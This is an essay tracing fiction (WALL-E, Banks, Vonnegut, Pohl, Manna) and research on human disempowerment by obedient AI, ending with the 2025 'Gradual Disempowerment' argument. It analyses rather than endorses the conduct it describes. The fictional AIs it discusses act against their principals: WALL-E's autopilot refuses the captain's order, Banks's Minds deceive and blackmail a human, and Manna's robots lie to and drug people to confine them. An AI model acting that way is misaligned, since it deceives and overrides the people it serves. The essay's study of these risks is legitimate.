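In the film *WALL-E* (2008), humans left an Earth covered in rubbish 700 years ago, and their descendants live on the Axiom, a luxury spaceship built by a company called Buy n Large. They float about on reclining chairs with screens in front of their faces, robots bring their meals, and they can barely stand. WALL-E, a rubbish-collecting robot, follows a probe named EVE to the ship. EVE has found a living plant on Earth, which is evidence that people could go home. The captain decides to return, but the autopilot, Auto, refuses, because the head of Buy n Large secretly ordered it centuries ago never to go back. The captain struggles to his feet and switches it off.

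In *WALL-E*, robots give the passengers what they ask for, and the passengers are harmed by never having to do anything for themselves. In CinemaBlend's *WALL-E's Andrew Stanton*, the film's director said a NASA adviser had told him that astronauts lose bone. He decided that people who lost their purpose would then lose their strength too, and made the passengers "big babies". He denied having a political or ecological message and said his theme was love breaking people out of their routines. He told WORLD, a Christian magazine, that he liked the idea of a machine that was more interested in the point of living than people were.

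Auto is obedient too, but to the wrong person. Pixar, which made the film, describes it as "seemingly dutiful to the captain" while carrying a hidden mandate. Auto has two superiors who disagree, and it obeys the one who has been dead for centuries. It has not malfunctioned, and it isn't ambitious. Christiano's definition assumes a single operator, so it doesn't settle whom Auto should obey.

The order may have been reasonable when Earth looked beyond saving. The mistake was to leave nobody able to revise it when plants began to grow again. If the order had expired after 50 years unless renewed, the captain could have turned the ship round. He wins because the ship's designers gave it a manual switch and he is still just able to reach it. Sledge had no such switch, and an off switch would not have saved Vashti, because she needed someone to keep the Machine running.

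The passengers recover quickly once something disturbs their routine. Two of them, John and Mary, look up from their screens and notice each other, and the captain starts asking about farming. This is much more hopeful than Forster's ending, but no better supported. The speed of recovery would depend on the skill. An adult can learn to cook in a few months, but a country that had closed its medical schools would need more than a decade to train new surgeons, and would first have to find someone to teach them.

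The passengers' rescue is also a matter of luck. WALL-E is in love with EVE and, as The New York Review of Books points out, does not mean to overturn the order on the ship. Without him, the passengers might have stayed contentedly in their chairs for another 700 years.

### Living well without being needed

Whether that would have been so bad depends partly on whether people need to be useful. The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks thought they could live very well in a civilisation that did not need their work. His novels about the Culture, which began appearing in 1987, describe some thirty trillion people whose ships and artificial worlds are run by immensely capable AIs called Minds. In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) warned that "It's only a story", then explained how the Culture was supposed to work. Machines do all the necessary labour, and human work is indistinguishable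 from play or a hobby.

The Culture's people have far more freedom than Kuno or Underhill. Nothing is compulsory, anyone can call a vote on anything, and people may leave, although they then lose access to the Culture's technology. When the Culture voted to go to war, the ships and worlds that disagreed declared themselves neutral, and many never fully rejoined. There are some limits, such as the drone that follows a murderer for the rest of his life to make sure he doesn't kill again.

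Banks accepted that people would lose most of the competence needed to run a society like the Culture. The Minds do not need humans on their ships, and he put the status of those aboard somewhere between "passengers, pets and parasites". But the Culture is much harder to break than Forster's Machine, because each of its largest ships holds everything the Culture knows and can do anything the Culture can do. Its people do not all depend on one facility, like the power station in France in Forster's story.

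Banks worried more about purpose. He wrote that people "hate to feel useless" and that a life of pure enjoyment would seem slightly empty. The Culture therefore has people supervise its factories more or less closely depending on how many want to do it. It also has a section called Contact, which tries to help less fortunate civilisations and so lets everyone else feel "vicariously useful". So Banks thought people could live without being needed as long as they felt they contributed something.

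This feeling might not survive the knowledge that a Mind could do the job better. In *Look to Windward* (2000), a composer asks the Mind that runs his world why anyone should write a symphony if the Mind could write one just as good. The Mind compares him to climbers, who struggle for days to reach a summit even though they know they may find people picnicking there who came by aircraft.

People already do something similar. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and millions of people still play. But few chess players ever relied on the game to structure their days, as many people rely on work. After the textile factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, sociologists found that the villagers borrowed far fewer library books, even though they now had all day to read. They had also become very poor, which nobody in the Culture is, so it is hard to know how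 much of their apathy came from losing work and how much from losing wages.

The Culture answers the worry about purpose better than the worry about power. Nobody owns the Minds or gives them orders. Their AI designers make them want to live and enjoy existence, and Banks thought it quite possible that such machines would choose to help the civilisation they came from. People's comfort therefore depends on the Minds' good character. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, points to the Culture's "dark places" and suggests that the Culture may contain the beginnings of its own critique.

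Voting protects people less than it seems to, because machines usually carry out what the voters decide. Banks remarked that even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen when their passengers suggest a detour. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a drone tempts a bored champion into cheating and then blackmails him into accepting a mission to a cruel empire, where his skill at its national game helps bring it down. The Minds have good reasons for wanting the empire gone, but they do not tell him the real purpose of his mission. If Minds like these took orders from an owner, everyone else would have to hope that the owner's reasons were as good.

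## Fiction about who owns the obedient machines

Unlike the Minds that run Banks's Culture, the machines in stories by three American writers have owners. These machines work as intended, and people's lives depend on the rules about who gets the goods, who may work and who makes the decisions.

### A factory town without workers

Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952) is set in Ilium, New York, ten years after a war that American factories supplied almost without workers. Managers and engineers live in one part of town, and the machines fill another. Almost everyone else lives across the river in Homestead, and few people on either side have any reason to cross the bridge.

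Vonnegut worked as a publicist for General Electric from 1947 to 1950. In a 1973 interview for *Playboy*, he told David Standish about a computer-run milling machine he saw there, which cut rotors for jet engines. Paying a machinist to cut them was very expensive. The men working on the machine expected "little boxes" and punched cards to run all sorts of machines. Vonnegut thought this made perfect sense and saw no malice in it, but he felt sorry for the people who had got their dignity from their work.

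Paul Proteus, who manages the Ilium Works, credits the mathematician Norbert Wiener with the idea that the first industrial revolution devalued muscle work and the second devalued routine mental work. When his secretary asks whether there will be a third, Paul says that thinking machines may already have begun it, and he hopes he won't live to see them take over the real brainwork. Wiener had warned in 1948 that the average person might end up with nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. Vonnegut also admired him for refusing to share his work with industry or the government, though Wiener's 1947 public letter of refusal was about guided missiles, not factories.

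About thirteen years before the story begins, Paul and two colleagues ask a foreman for his best machinist. He picks Rudy Hertz, who is close to retirement. They record Rudy's movements at the lathe on tape, then buy him a beer. A copy of that tape now runs fifty lathes, while Rudy sits in a Homestead bar, still proud that they chose him. Hanson's lenders also copy skilled workers, but each copy earns a wage, whereas Rudy's employers copy only his skill and owe him nothing for it. If each lathe made a shaft every five minutes, day and night, a royalty of one cent a shaft would pay him $144 a day.

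Nobody in Homestead goes hungry. The government taxes machines and incomes, and people who cannot compete with a machine join either the Army or the Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps, known as the "Reeks and Wrecks". Paul drives past about forty corps members standing around a pothole two feet wide. Four decades later, Moravec proposed a similar arrangement in which citizens would not have to work.

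But a secure income does not bring these people respect. In the bar, a man tells Paul that his son is clever with his hands but has failed the national test, in which 600 candidates competed for 27 college places. Paul suggests that the boy open a repair shop. The father replies that every laid-off man had the same idea, and Ilium does not have enough broken things for them all to fix.

The citizens' votes do not give them much power either. A computer called EPICAC decides how many refrigerators and door knobs the country will have, what they will cost, and how many engineers it needs to make them. A board of industrialists shares the planning. The elected president, a handsome television performer who never finished high school, reads speeches that other people write. A visiting ruler, the Shah of Bratpuhr, keeps mistaking the road crews for slaves, although his guide insists that they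 are citizens with a vote.

Industry is still in private hands, but owners hardly appear in the novel. Rank depends on degrees and test scores, and even the elite can lose it. One brilliant engineer designs a device that does his own job, and the personnel machines send him to the Reeks and Wrecks. The Shah's guide loses his doctorate over an unmet college physical education requirement, and the same machines start fraud proceedings against him for the salary he has drawn. Shares in the factories would have made Rudy richer, but would not have given the boy a place at the works or Homestead any influence over EPICAC's plans.

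### The revolt and the drinks machine

A secret group, the Ghost Shirt Society, recruits Paul by drugging him and threatening to kill him if he leaves. It sends out a manifesto in his name while he is asleep. In it, the group complains of "lawlessness", meaning that any machine able to replace people economically does so, whatever anybody wants. The group accepts that some replacement may be good, but asks that someone consider how a new machine will affect people's lives before introducing it, and keep it out if necessary, much as a regulator does with a new medicine.

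Americans in the novel did owe their lives to better machines during the wars, and a country that had held back its machines then might have lost. Now the wars are over and a committee has stopped American firms from competing with one another, so the country could probably adopt such a rule safely. Its leaders do not want one because they believe that more efficient machines always make life better.

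The rebels plan to seize the factories and decide calmly which machines to keep. Instead, drunken crowds blow up the sewage plant and set out to smash the bakery. The revolt fails in most cities. The next morning, people in the wrecked railway station gather round a machine that dispenses Orange-O, a drink almost nobody could stomach before. Two men have mended it, and the crowd applauds and queues for a cup. One of the men had been desperately unhappy without work. Now he is smiling, and Paul supposes that the work he most likes doing with his hands is "replacing men like himself with machines".

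This adds a cause that the economists and philosophers mostly left out. These men rebuild the machine because they enjoy it, as Paul enjoyed recording Rudy, and not because a rival forces them to. Vonnegut may have based this on the scientists he met at General Electric around 1949, whom he described to Standish as innocents who did not worry about how others would use their discoveries. The pleasure of tinkering explains why people keep inventing, but not why they then let their inventions determine who gets to work. Repairing one drinks machine puts nobody out of work. To recreate the old Ilium, somebody would also have to install such machines everywhere and bar people without degrees from the jobs that remained.

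### A duty to consume

Frederik Pohl's "The Midas Plague" appeared in the magazine *Galaxy* in April 1954. Factories in the story produce so much that the government makes people consume the surplus. Ration books set the minimum each household must consume, and the poor have the highest quotas, while the rich may live simply. Morey Fry is poor, so he has to get through huge amounts of food, clothes and furniture. His new wife, Cherry, comes from a wealthier family and is not used to consuming so much. According to LibraryThing, the idea came from *Galaxy*'s editor, Horace Gold, who had already offered it to almost all his regular writers.

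Moravec worried that robots would fill warehouses with essentials that people without wages could not buy. In Pohl's story, people can have more goods than they want. Suppose factories make 100 shirts a year for each person, and a person normally wears out ten. In Moravec's version people cannot afford even the ten, while in Pohl's the law requires them to wear out the other ninety too. *Pohl, Frederik. 'The Midas Plague'* (2016) reads his fiction of this period as being about people who become increasingly like machines. Morey resembles one because eating and wearing things out have become his job.

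The obvious objection is that the factories could make fewer shirts. As *Rent Seeking in SF* (2025) points out, a market would deal with the glut through bankruptcies, idle plants and falling prices. *Frederik Pohl*, Ansible's review of a later Pohl collection, calls the story's idea the "Original Daft Premise". But governments sometimes keep production above what people will buy. In the 1950s the United States guaranteed farmers minimum prices for some crops and had to buy the surplus. Three months after Pohl's story appeared, Congress passed a law to send surplus food abroad. The glut in the story is therefore less absurd than the quota, because a government that wants to protect producers can store the surplus or give it away without forcing people to consume it.

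Morey secretly sets his household robots to wear his clothes and use his sports equipment. He expects punishment when the authorities find out, but they adopt the idea. SFcrowsnest's *Midas World by Frederick Pohl (book review)* describes him as changing the law so that robots can spend. The Ration Board requires the robots to have "satisfaction circuits", so that they use things up roughly as a person would.

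This is a relief for Morey, but it leaves the economy without much purpose. The quota was meant to ensure that somebody used what the factories made, but a robot can meet it by wearing out shoes that nobody wanted. Alexander doubted that anyone would pay for a closed loop of steel and robots, because no customer would want it, but in Pohl's story the law creates the demand.

The waste does little harm as long as energy and materials cost almost nothing. If land or ore were scarce, the robots would be using up things people needed. Pohl returned to this future in the 1980s and collected the stories in *Midas World*. In one, according to EBSCO's article on the book, robots fear that a human family will ruin their neighbourhood because humans can reproduce exponentially. They drive the family out by pumping the smell of rotting garbage through the ventilation.

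### Two societies with the same robots

*Manna* (2003), by Marshall Brain, the founder of the website HowStuffWorks, opens in a fast-food restaurant in North Carolina. Workers there wear headsets, through which a program called Manna tells them what to do next. Other chains copy the idea. Later, an $8,000 computer module lets robots see well enough to cook, clean and stack shelves, and the restaurant chain has Manna direct robots instead of people. Because software already does the managing, employers only have to replace the workers who follow its instructions. About half of American workers have low-paid service jobs of the kind the new robots can do.

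The narrator, Jacob, keeps his job in education for longer than most. When he loses it, he cannot pay his rent, and no relative or friend can take him in. The system already has this information, and two robots escort him to a bus, which takes him to a welfare block made of a cheap foamed clay called terrafoam. Each block is a windowless brown cube that holds 76,800 people in rooms five feet by ten, and the government is adding bunk beds to double that number. The food is decent and the robots are polite. If he walks too far, they turn him back with an excuse, such as a rabid dog in the next zone. If he keeps going, they inject him and he wakes up in his room.

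Brain's wealthy Americans still control the government, the army and the robot police, and only candidates they support can get on the ballot. Cameras and microphones cover almost every public space, and the police jail anyone who talks about protesting. Jacob has no chance of starting a revolt, whereas Homestead's rebels at least had human guards to fight.

Jacob cannot understand why the rich are so mean when everyone could be on holiday. His roommate, Burt, reminds him that his family once had a swimming pool and $300 a day while billions of people lived on a dollar or two. Artir had suggested that very rich owners of robots could make everyone else comfortable by giving away a tiny fraction of their wealth. Burt would reply that people in rich countries could already do much more for the world's poor, but mostly do not. This is good evidence of how people treat distant strangers, but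 weaker evidence of how they treat fellow citizens, on whom many rich countries spend a large part of their income. Terrafoam moves the poor out of sight, which makes them easier to ignore.

Then two women arrive to tell Jacob that his father bought him shares in the Australia Project. Its founder, Eric Renson, sold a billion shares at $1,000 each. He spent $250 billion on 1.5 million square miles of outback and about $600 billion on mines, factories and other resources. Residents don't have to work. Each can use only one share, which entitles them to 1,000 credits a week to spend on goods that robots make from recycled materials. A house costs 100 to 500 credits a week and an outfit might cost six.

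The resources seem sufficient. The land Renson bought comes to about an acre for each shareholder. If solar panels covered a tenth of it, they might supply 20 kilowatts per person, roughly twice what the average American now uses for all purposes.

Both societies have robots that can do nearly all the work, and both watch their residents closely. The main difference is that the robots' owners in America want to spend as little as possible on the residents of the blocks, while in Australia the residents are the shareholders. Surveillance also differs, because the Australian system logs both everyone's movements and anyone who looks them up.

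| | Income | Status | Political power |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Player Piano* | Comfortable pay, funded partly by taxes on machines | Depends on tests and degrees | Everyone votes, but a board and a computer do the planning |
| "The Midas Plague" | More goods than anyone wants | Higher for people who may consume less | A Ration Board sets the quotas |
| *Manna*, United States | A bunk and three meals a day | The rich keep the unemployed out of sight | The rich choose the candidates and control the robot police |
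| *Manna*, Australia | An equal weekly allowance | Equal wealth, with respect for scientists and inventors | Residents vote, but must accept the founder's principles |

Vonnegut and Brain disagree about what people without jobs would miss. In Vonnegut's novel, Paul's manifesto claims that people cannot be happy unless they feel useful. Brain's Jacob ends up in a village where people build their own houses and make clay pots, and he has never been happier, although robots could do all of it for him. The disagreement may be smaller than it seems, because Homestead's residents live across the river from people who officially outrank them, while nobody in Australia is richer than Jacob. Some of Homestead's misery may therefore come from failing a test that others passed, rather than from the lack of work.

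### Whether shares would be enough

Shared ownership provides an income to those who have it, but people often lose it by selling their shares. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state firms. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and managers and well-connected investors ended up in control of much of the economy. Renson's rules guard against this by letting each Australian resident use only one share, so nobody can gain control by buying up the rest. Korinek and Stiglitz proposed a similar safeguard, which was to forbid people to sell their land to machines.

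But most people never get in. A billion shares would cover about an eighth of today's population, and someone living on two dollars a day could not have spared $1,000 for one. Jacob escapes because his father bought early, while his neighbours stay in their cubes. This is much like Hanson's advice to invest before the machines arrive. The American robots let Jacob leave because he is one less person to feed, so the project does nothing to weaken the owners who put him in a cube.

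Those who do get in depend on somebody to keep paying them. Alaska has paid its residents an equal yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans can vote against politicians who cut the dividend, and those politicians still need workers, taxpayers and police officers. Renson's shareholders can vote too, but their society does not need their labour, and robots provide security.

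The project could face competition from America, which spends very little on its unemployed and so could put more of its output into robots and weapons. Nobody in the story attacks Australia, and Brain does not say how the project would defend itself or whether it would have to cut the allowance to keep up.

Residents have an implant called Vertebrane, which connects their brains to the network and can run their bodies while their minds are elsewhere. Jacob himself raises the most serious problem when he asks what would stop someone from taking over the system and turning everyone into an army of zombies. His guide, Linda, answers that Vertebrane learns and judges for itself instead of blindly running programs, and that it has "a far more rigid moral code than most human beings do". The same is true of all the project's robots.

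Her answer has little to do with ownership. If the robots would refuse a tyrant's order because they judge it wrong, they might also refuse an order that a majority of shareholders had voted for. The residents would then rely on the machines' character, as people do in the Culture. If the robots instead always obeyed the majority, anyone who could fake the vote or change whose orders counted would control them all. The American robots evidently have no such moral code, or have one that permits imprisoning people, so the two societies' technology is not quite the same.

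Linda also says that at first the project's computers only ran code that people had written. A billion people owned equal shares then, but a few programmers could have done to them what the rich did to Jacob.

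## What the 2025 disempowerment argument took from these works

Kulveit and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. *Position* (2025), an eleven-page version by the same six authors, appeared later that year in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. In August 2025, Robert Wiblin interviewed one of the six, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, and summarised their claim as a loss of control "even if every AI does exactly what it's told". Several of the earlier writers had worked on this puzzle about obedient machines. Kulveit and colleagues cite some of them, though not always for the passages closest to their own argument.

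### What they cite, and what the originals contain

The oldest of these sources is Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which sorts catastrophes into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. Kulveit and colleagues quote his heading for one of the whimpers, "Our potential or even our core values are eroded by evolutionary development".

The slowness and permanence of Bostrom's whimper fit the 2025 scenario, but the mechanism is different. His whimper begins after a posthuman civilisation has arisen, when selection among fast-copying minds removes what people value. In the 2025 argument, ordinary people lose influence because firms and governments stop needing them, without anyone having to copy a mind. If people then lived on but could never develop further, Bostrom's scheme would class the outcome as a crunch. The scenario might also be a shriek, his word for a posthuman world that achieves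 only a narrow band of what was possible. One of his examples is a small group that controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals.

Bostrom's definition of an existential risk is more useful to the 2025 argument than his categories are. It covers a permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction, so permanent disempowerment can count as an existential catastrophe even if everybody is still alive.

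The 2025 paper also cites *Superintelligence*. The closest part of the book to its argument is the multipolar chapter, where Bostrom worries that the machines might feel nothing, leaving a "Disneyland with no children". The 2025 argument works just as well if the machines are conscious.

Kulveit and colleagues' oddest citation is of Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* for AI systems that own themselves, a possibility he raised and then doubted. In the first part of the Slate Star Codex essay, he wrote of "intelligent corporations controlled by nobody but themselves" and of robot companies owned by robot capitalists. In the second part, he largely argued against the idea, tentatively concluding that people would remain the last shareholders.

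Another passage in the essay would have supported their argument better. In it, Alexander's battery company loses its connection to human purposes as programs replace its people one at a time, which is close to the 2025 account of why institutions serve people at all. Later he connected the economy to the state as well, writing that people now keep up an "illusion" that electing Bernie Sanders could tame the corporations, and that an ascended economy would destroy that illusion.

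"Gradual Disempowerment" cites Hanson's *The Age of Em* and a paper by the economists Korinek and Stiglitz. Both describe economies in which most people can no longer compete for work, but neither goes as far as the 2025 paper's conclusion about politics. Hanson hoped that ems would leave human investors alone because ems would need the same property law. Korinek and Stiglitz worked out how a government could compensate the losers, and mostly set aside whether it would want to. But they also remarked that clever machines could remove employers' interest in public education, which is the 2025 argument applied to schools.

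Dafoe's 2015 article on technological determinism helps to explain why nobody refrains from replacing people with machines. A country that keeps people in jobs that machines could do better grows weaker than its neighbours, and must copy them or fall further behind. The theory fits the argument well except in its timescale. Dafoe thought competition decided outcomes over centuries, so his theory would support the argument less than it seems to if AI displaced people within a couple of decades.

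Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, cites the same article to explain technological determinism and then criticizes the 2025 scenario as an example of it. He also treats gradual scenarios as a new class and lists Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) among the accounts of sudden takeover, which is fair to most of the book but not to its multipolar chapter.

### Writers who were reading one another

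Three of the cited writers, Bostrom, Hanson and Alexander, had been in conversation for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. Bostrom thanked Hanson for comments on the 2002 paper. Alexander was reading *Superintelligence* in July 2014, and he quoted the Disneyland passage that year in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* on Slate Star Codex. He compared that world to Hanson's and mentioned that he and Hanson had argued about it. Two years later, *Ascended Economy?* grew out of his review of Hanson's book.

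Hanson's 1994 essay, which predates all of this, is missing from the 2025 reference list. Bostrom did cite it in 2002, along with two of Moravec's books and Joy's article, but those citations would be little help to a reader looking for wages or pensions. He cited Hanson's essay where he explained what an upload is, and Moravec's books where he discussed future computing power and superintelligence. He cited neither writer for economics, although some of their economics survived in his appendix on competition.

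### Why institutions served people in the first place

Moravec's pensioners, Hanson's investors and the workers whom Korinek and Stiglitz wanted to compensate all depend on governments and courts continuing to protect people who no longer work. Kulveit and colleagues' most important addition is a general reason to doubt that this protection would last.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people keep large social systems on their side in two ways. They do so explicitly when they vote or choose what to buy. They also do so implicitly, because the economy, the state and culture cannot run without human labour and thought, and so have to take some account of what humans need and will put up with. The paper notes that this implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

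Suppose a president wants to cancel an election and needs 200 officials to carry out the order. Each has a 5% chance of refusing in a way that stops the plan. If they decide independently, the chance that all 200 comply is about 0.004% (0.95^200). If obedient software replaces all but five of them, the chance rises to about 77% (0.95^5), even though nobody has changed the constitution and the software has done only what its operator asked. Real officials influence one another, so the true figures would be different, but the president would still have far fewer people to persuade.

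Explicit control weakens too. Most shoppers influence firms with money they earn by working, so those who lose their wages also lose much of that influence. And where a system already rewards something people dislike, machines may pursue the reward harder than people did. For example, a program told to maximise sales would run a cruel story that would sell well, even though a human editor might drop it.

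Harari made part of this case in 2016, when he argued that armies and factories valued ordinary people because they needed them. The 2025 version covers thinking as well as labour, and it treats culture as a separate system. As long as people write and pass on songs, news and political slogans, these have to get through human minds to spread. That filter matters less as machines make more culture and exchange it with one another. Before 2019 this possibility came up mostly in fiction, or in asides such as Moravec's remark about companies that manipulate their customers.

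Kulveit and colleagues also discuss rentier states, whose governments live mainly on income such as oil revenue and depend little on their citizens' work. Moravec had cited Kuwait and its neighbours as evidence that people could be happy without doing most of the work. Kulveit and colleagues treat such states as a warning about what happens to governments that can fund themselves without their citizens. Both readings could be right, since people may be content and still have very little say in how they are governed.

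### When each safeguard relies on another

Days after the paper came out, Kulveit described a common way of dismissing it in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. People who worry about the economy are told that states can regulate it, those who worry about the state are told that culture can influence it, and those who worry about culture are told that economic power can shape it. He accepted that each reply was reasonable, but argued that a falling need for humans weakens all three systems at once, so every reply relies on a system that is itself weakening. He had seen this pattern especially often among people who specialise in one of the three.

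In the earlier literature, Sachs and Kotlikoff relied on the government to impose their levy. Moravec left his tax to the voters and did not consider how the persuasive companies he described might influence them. Dafoe's 2018 agenda dealt with repression, lost jobs and competition under separate headings.

How much this matters depends on whether the failures are connected. Suppose the economy, the state and culture each have a 20% chance of ceasing to serve people, and any one that still serves them can restore the other two. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.8% (0.2³). If one cause tends to make all three fail together, the chance could be close to 20%.

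Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the failures make one another worse. A firm that no longer needs staff can spend part of its profits on persuading the public that a tax on machines would be backward. If the tax fails, the firm has more to spend next time. Several earlier writers had each described one step in this process. Alexander wrote about companies that take over their regulators, and Korinek and Stiglitz wrote about inventors who lobby against taxes. The 2025 paper joins such steps into a loop and adds culture, which is probably its largest advance on the economists.

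### Rich without influence

The 2025 paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than they are today but have less and less influence over what happens. In the absolute case, they can no longer secure what they need. The paper applies this distinction to culture and the state as well as to the economy. Roughly, a citizen is disempowered in the relative sense if her government looks after her but ignores her opinions, and in the absolute sense if it has stopped looking after her.

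Bostrom had made almost the same distinction 23 years earlier, in the appendix to his 2002 paper. He separated a relative sense of "outcompeted" from an absolute one, and thought that near-perfect enforcement of property rights would limit the damage to the relative kind. Kulveit and colleagues quote from this paper but do not credit it with the distinction. Hanson's 1994 phrase "rich but marginalized lineage" describes the milder, relative outcome.

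The 2025 argument changes what the distinction implies. Bostrom asked what would follow if property rights held or failed. In the 2025 account, the courts and police that enforce those rights belong to a state that people may also be losing control of. Suppose the economy grows 180-fold while humans' share of all income falls from 90% to 1%. Their income has doubled, and if the law holds, they have lost only their relative position. But the holders of the other 99% now have far more money to spend on changing the law. A relative loss can therefore turn into an absolute one, with little warning for people who look only at their own bank balances.

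### Works missing from the reference list

The January 2025 list does not include Hanson's 1994 essay, Moravec, Joy, Bostrom's 2004 paper on evolution, Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch*, or the article in which Zwetsloot and Dafoe named structural risk. It also omits *Homo Deus*, and Harari appears only as a co-author of a 2023 paper led by Yoshua Bengio.

The authors may still have read these works, and a paper about the economy, culture and the state could never cite everything relevant. Readers lose fairly little from the omission of the 2004 paper, because the 2002 appendix outlines the same argument. Omitting Harari is more serious, since his claim about usefulness is the nearest popular precedent for the 2025 paper's central idea. The omission of structural risk is also surprising, because the term already described harm that requires neither a malfunction nor a villain, and the 2025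 paper cites one of the people who coined it.

Others have since suggested precursors to the argument. Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), called it one of the smarter arguments he had seen, though he was "very far from convinced". He asked when humans had ever been in control, and added that Hanson had realised this "a few years ago" and was still worried about it. Cowen next discussed the lack of a reliable competitive process in culture, so he probably meant Hanson's more recent thinking about culture, not the uploads of 1994 or the ems of 2016.

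Zvi Mowshowitz came to the argument through Alexander's essay, and had written *Moloch Hasn't Won* about the traps it describes. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he welcomed the 2025 paper and said he had been trying to make a version of the same point for a while, "with little success".
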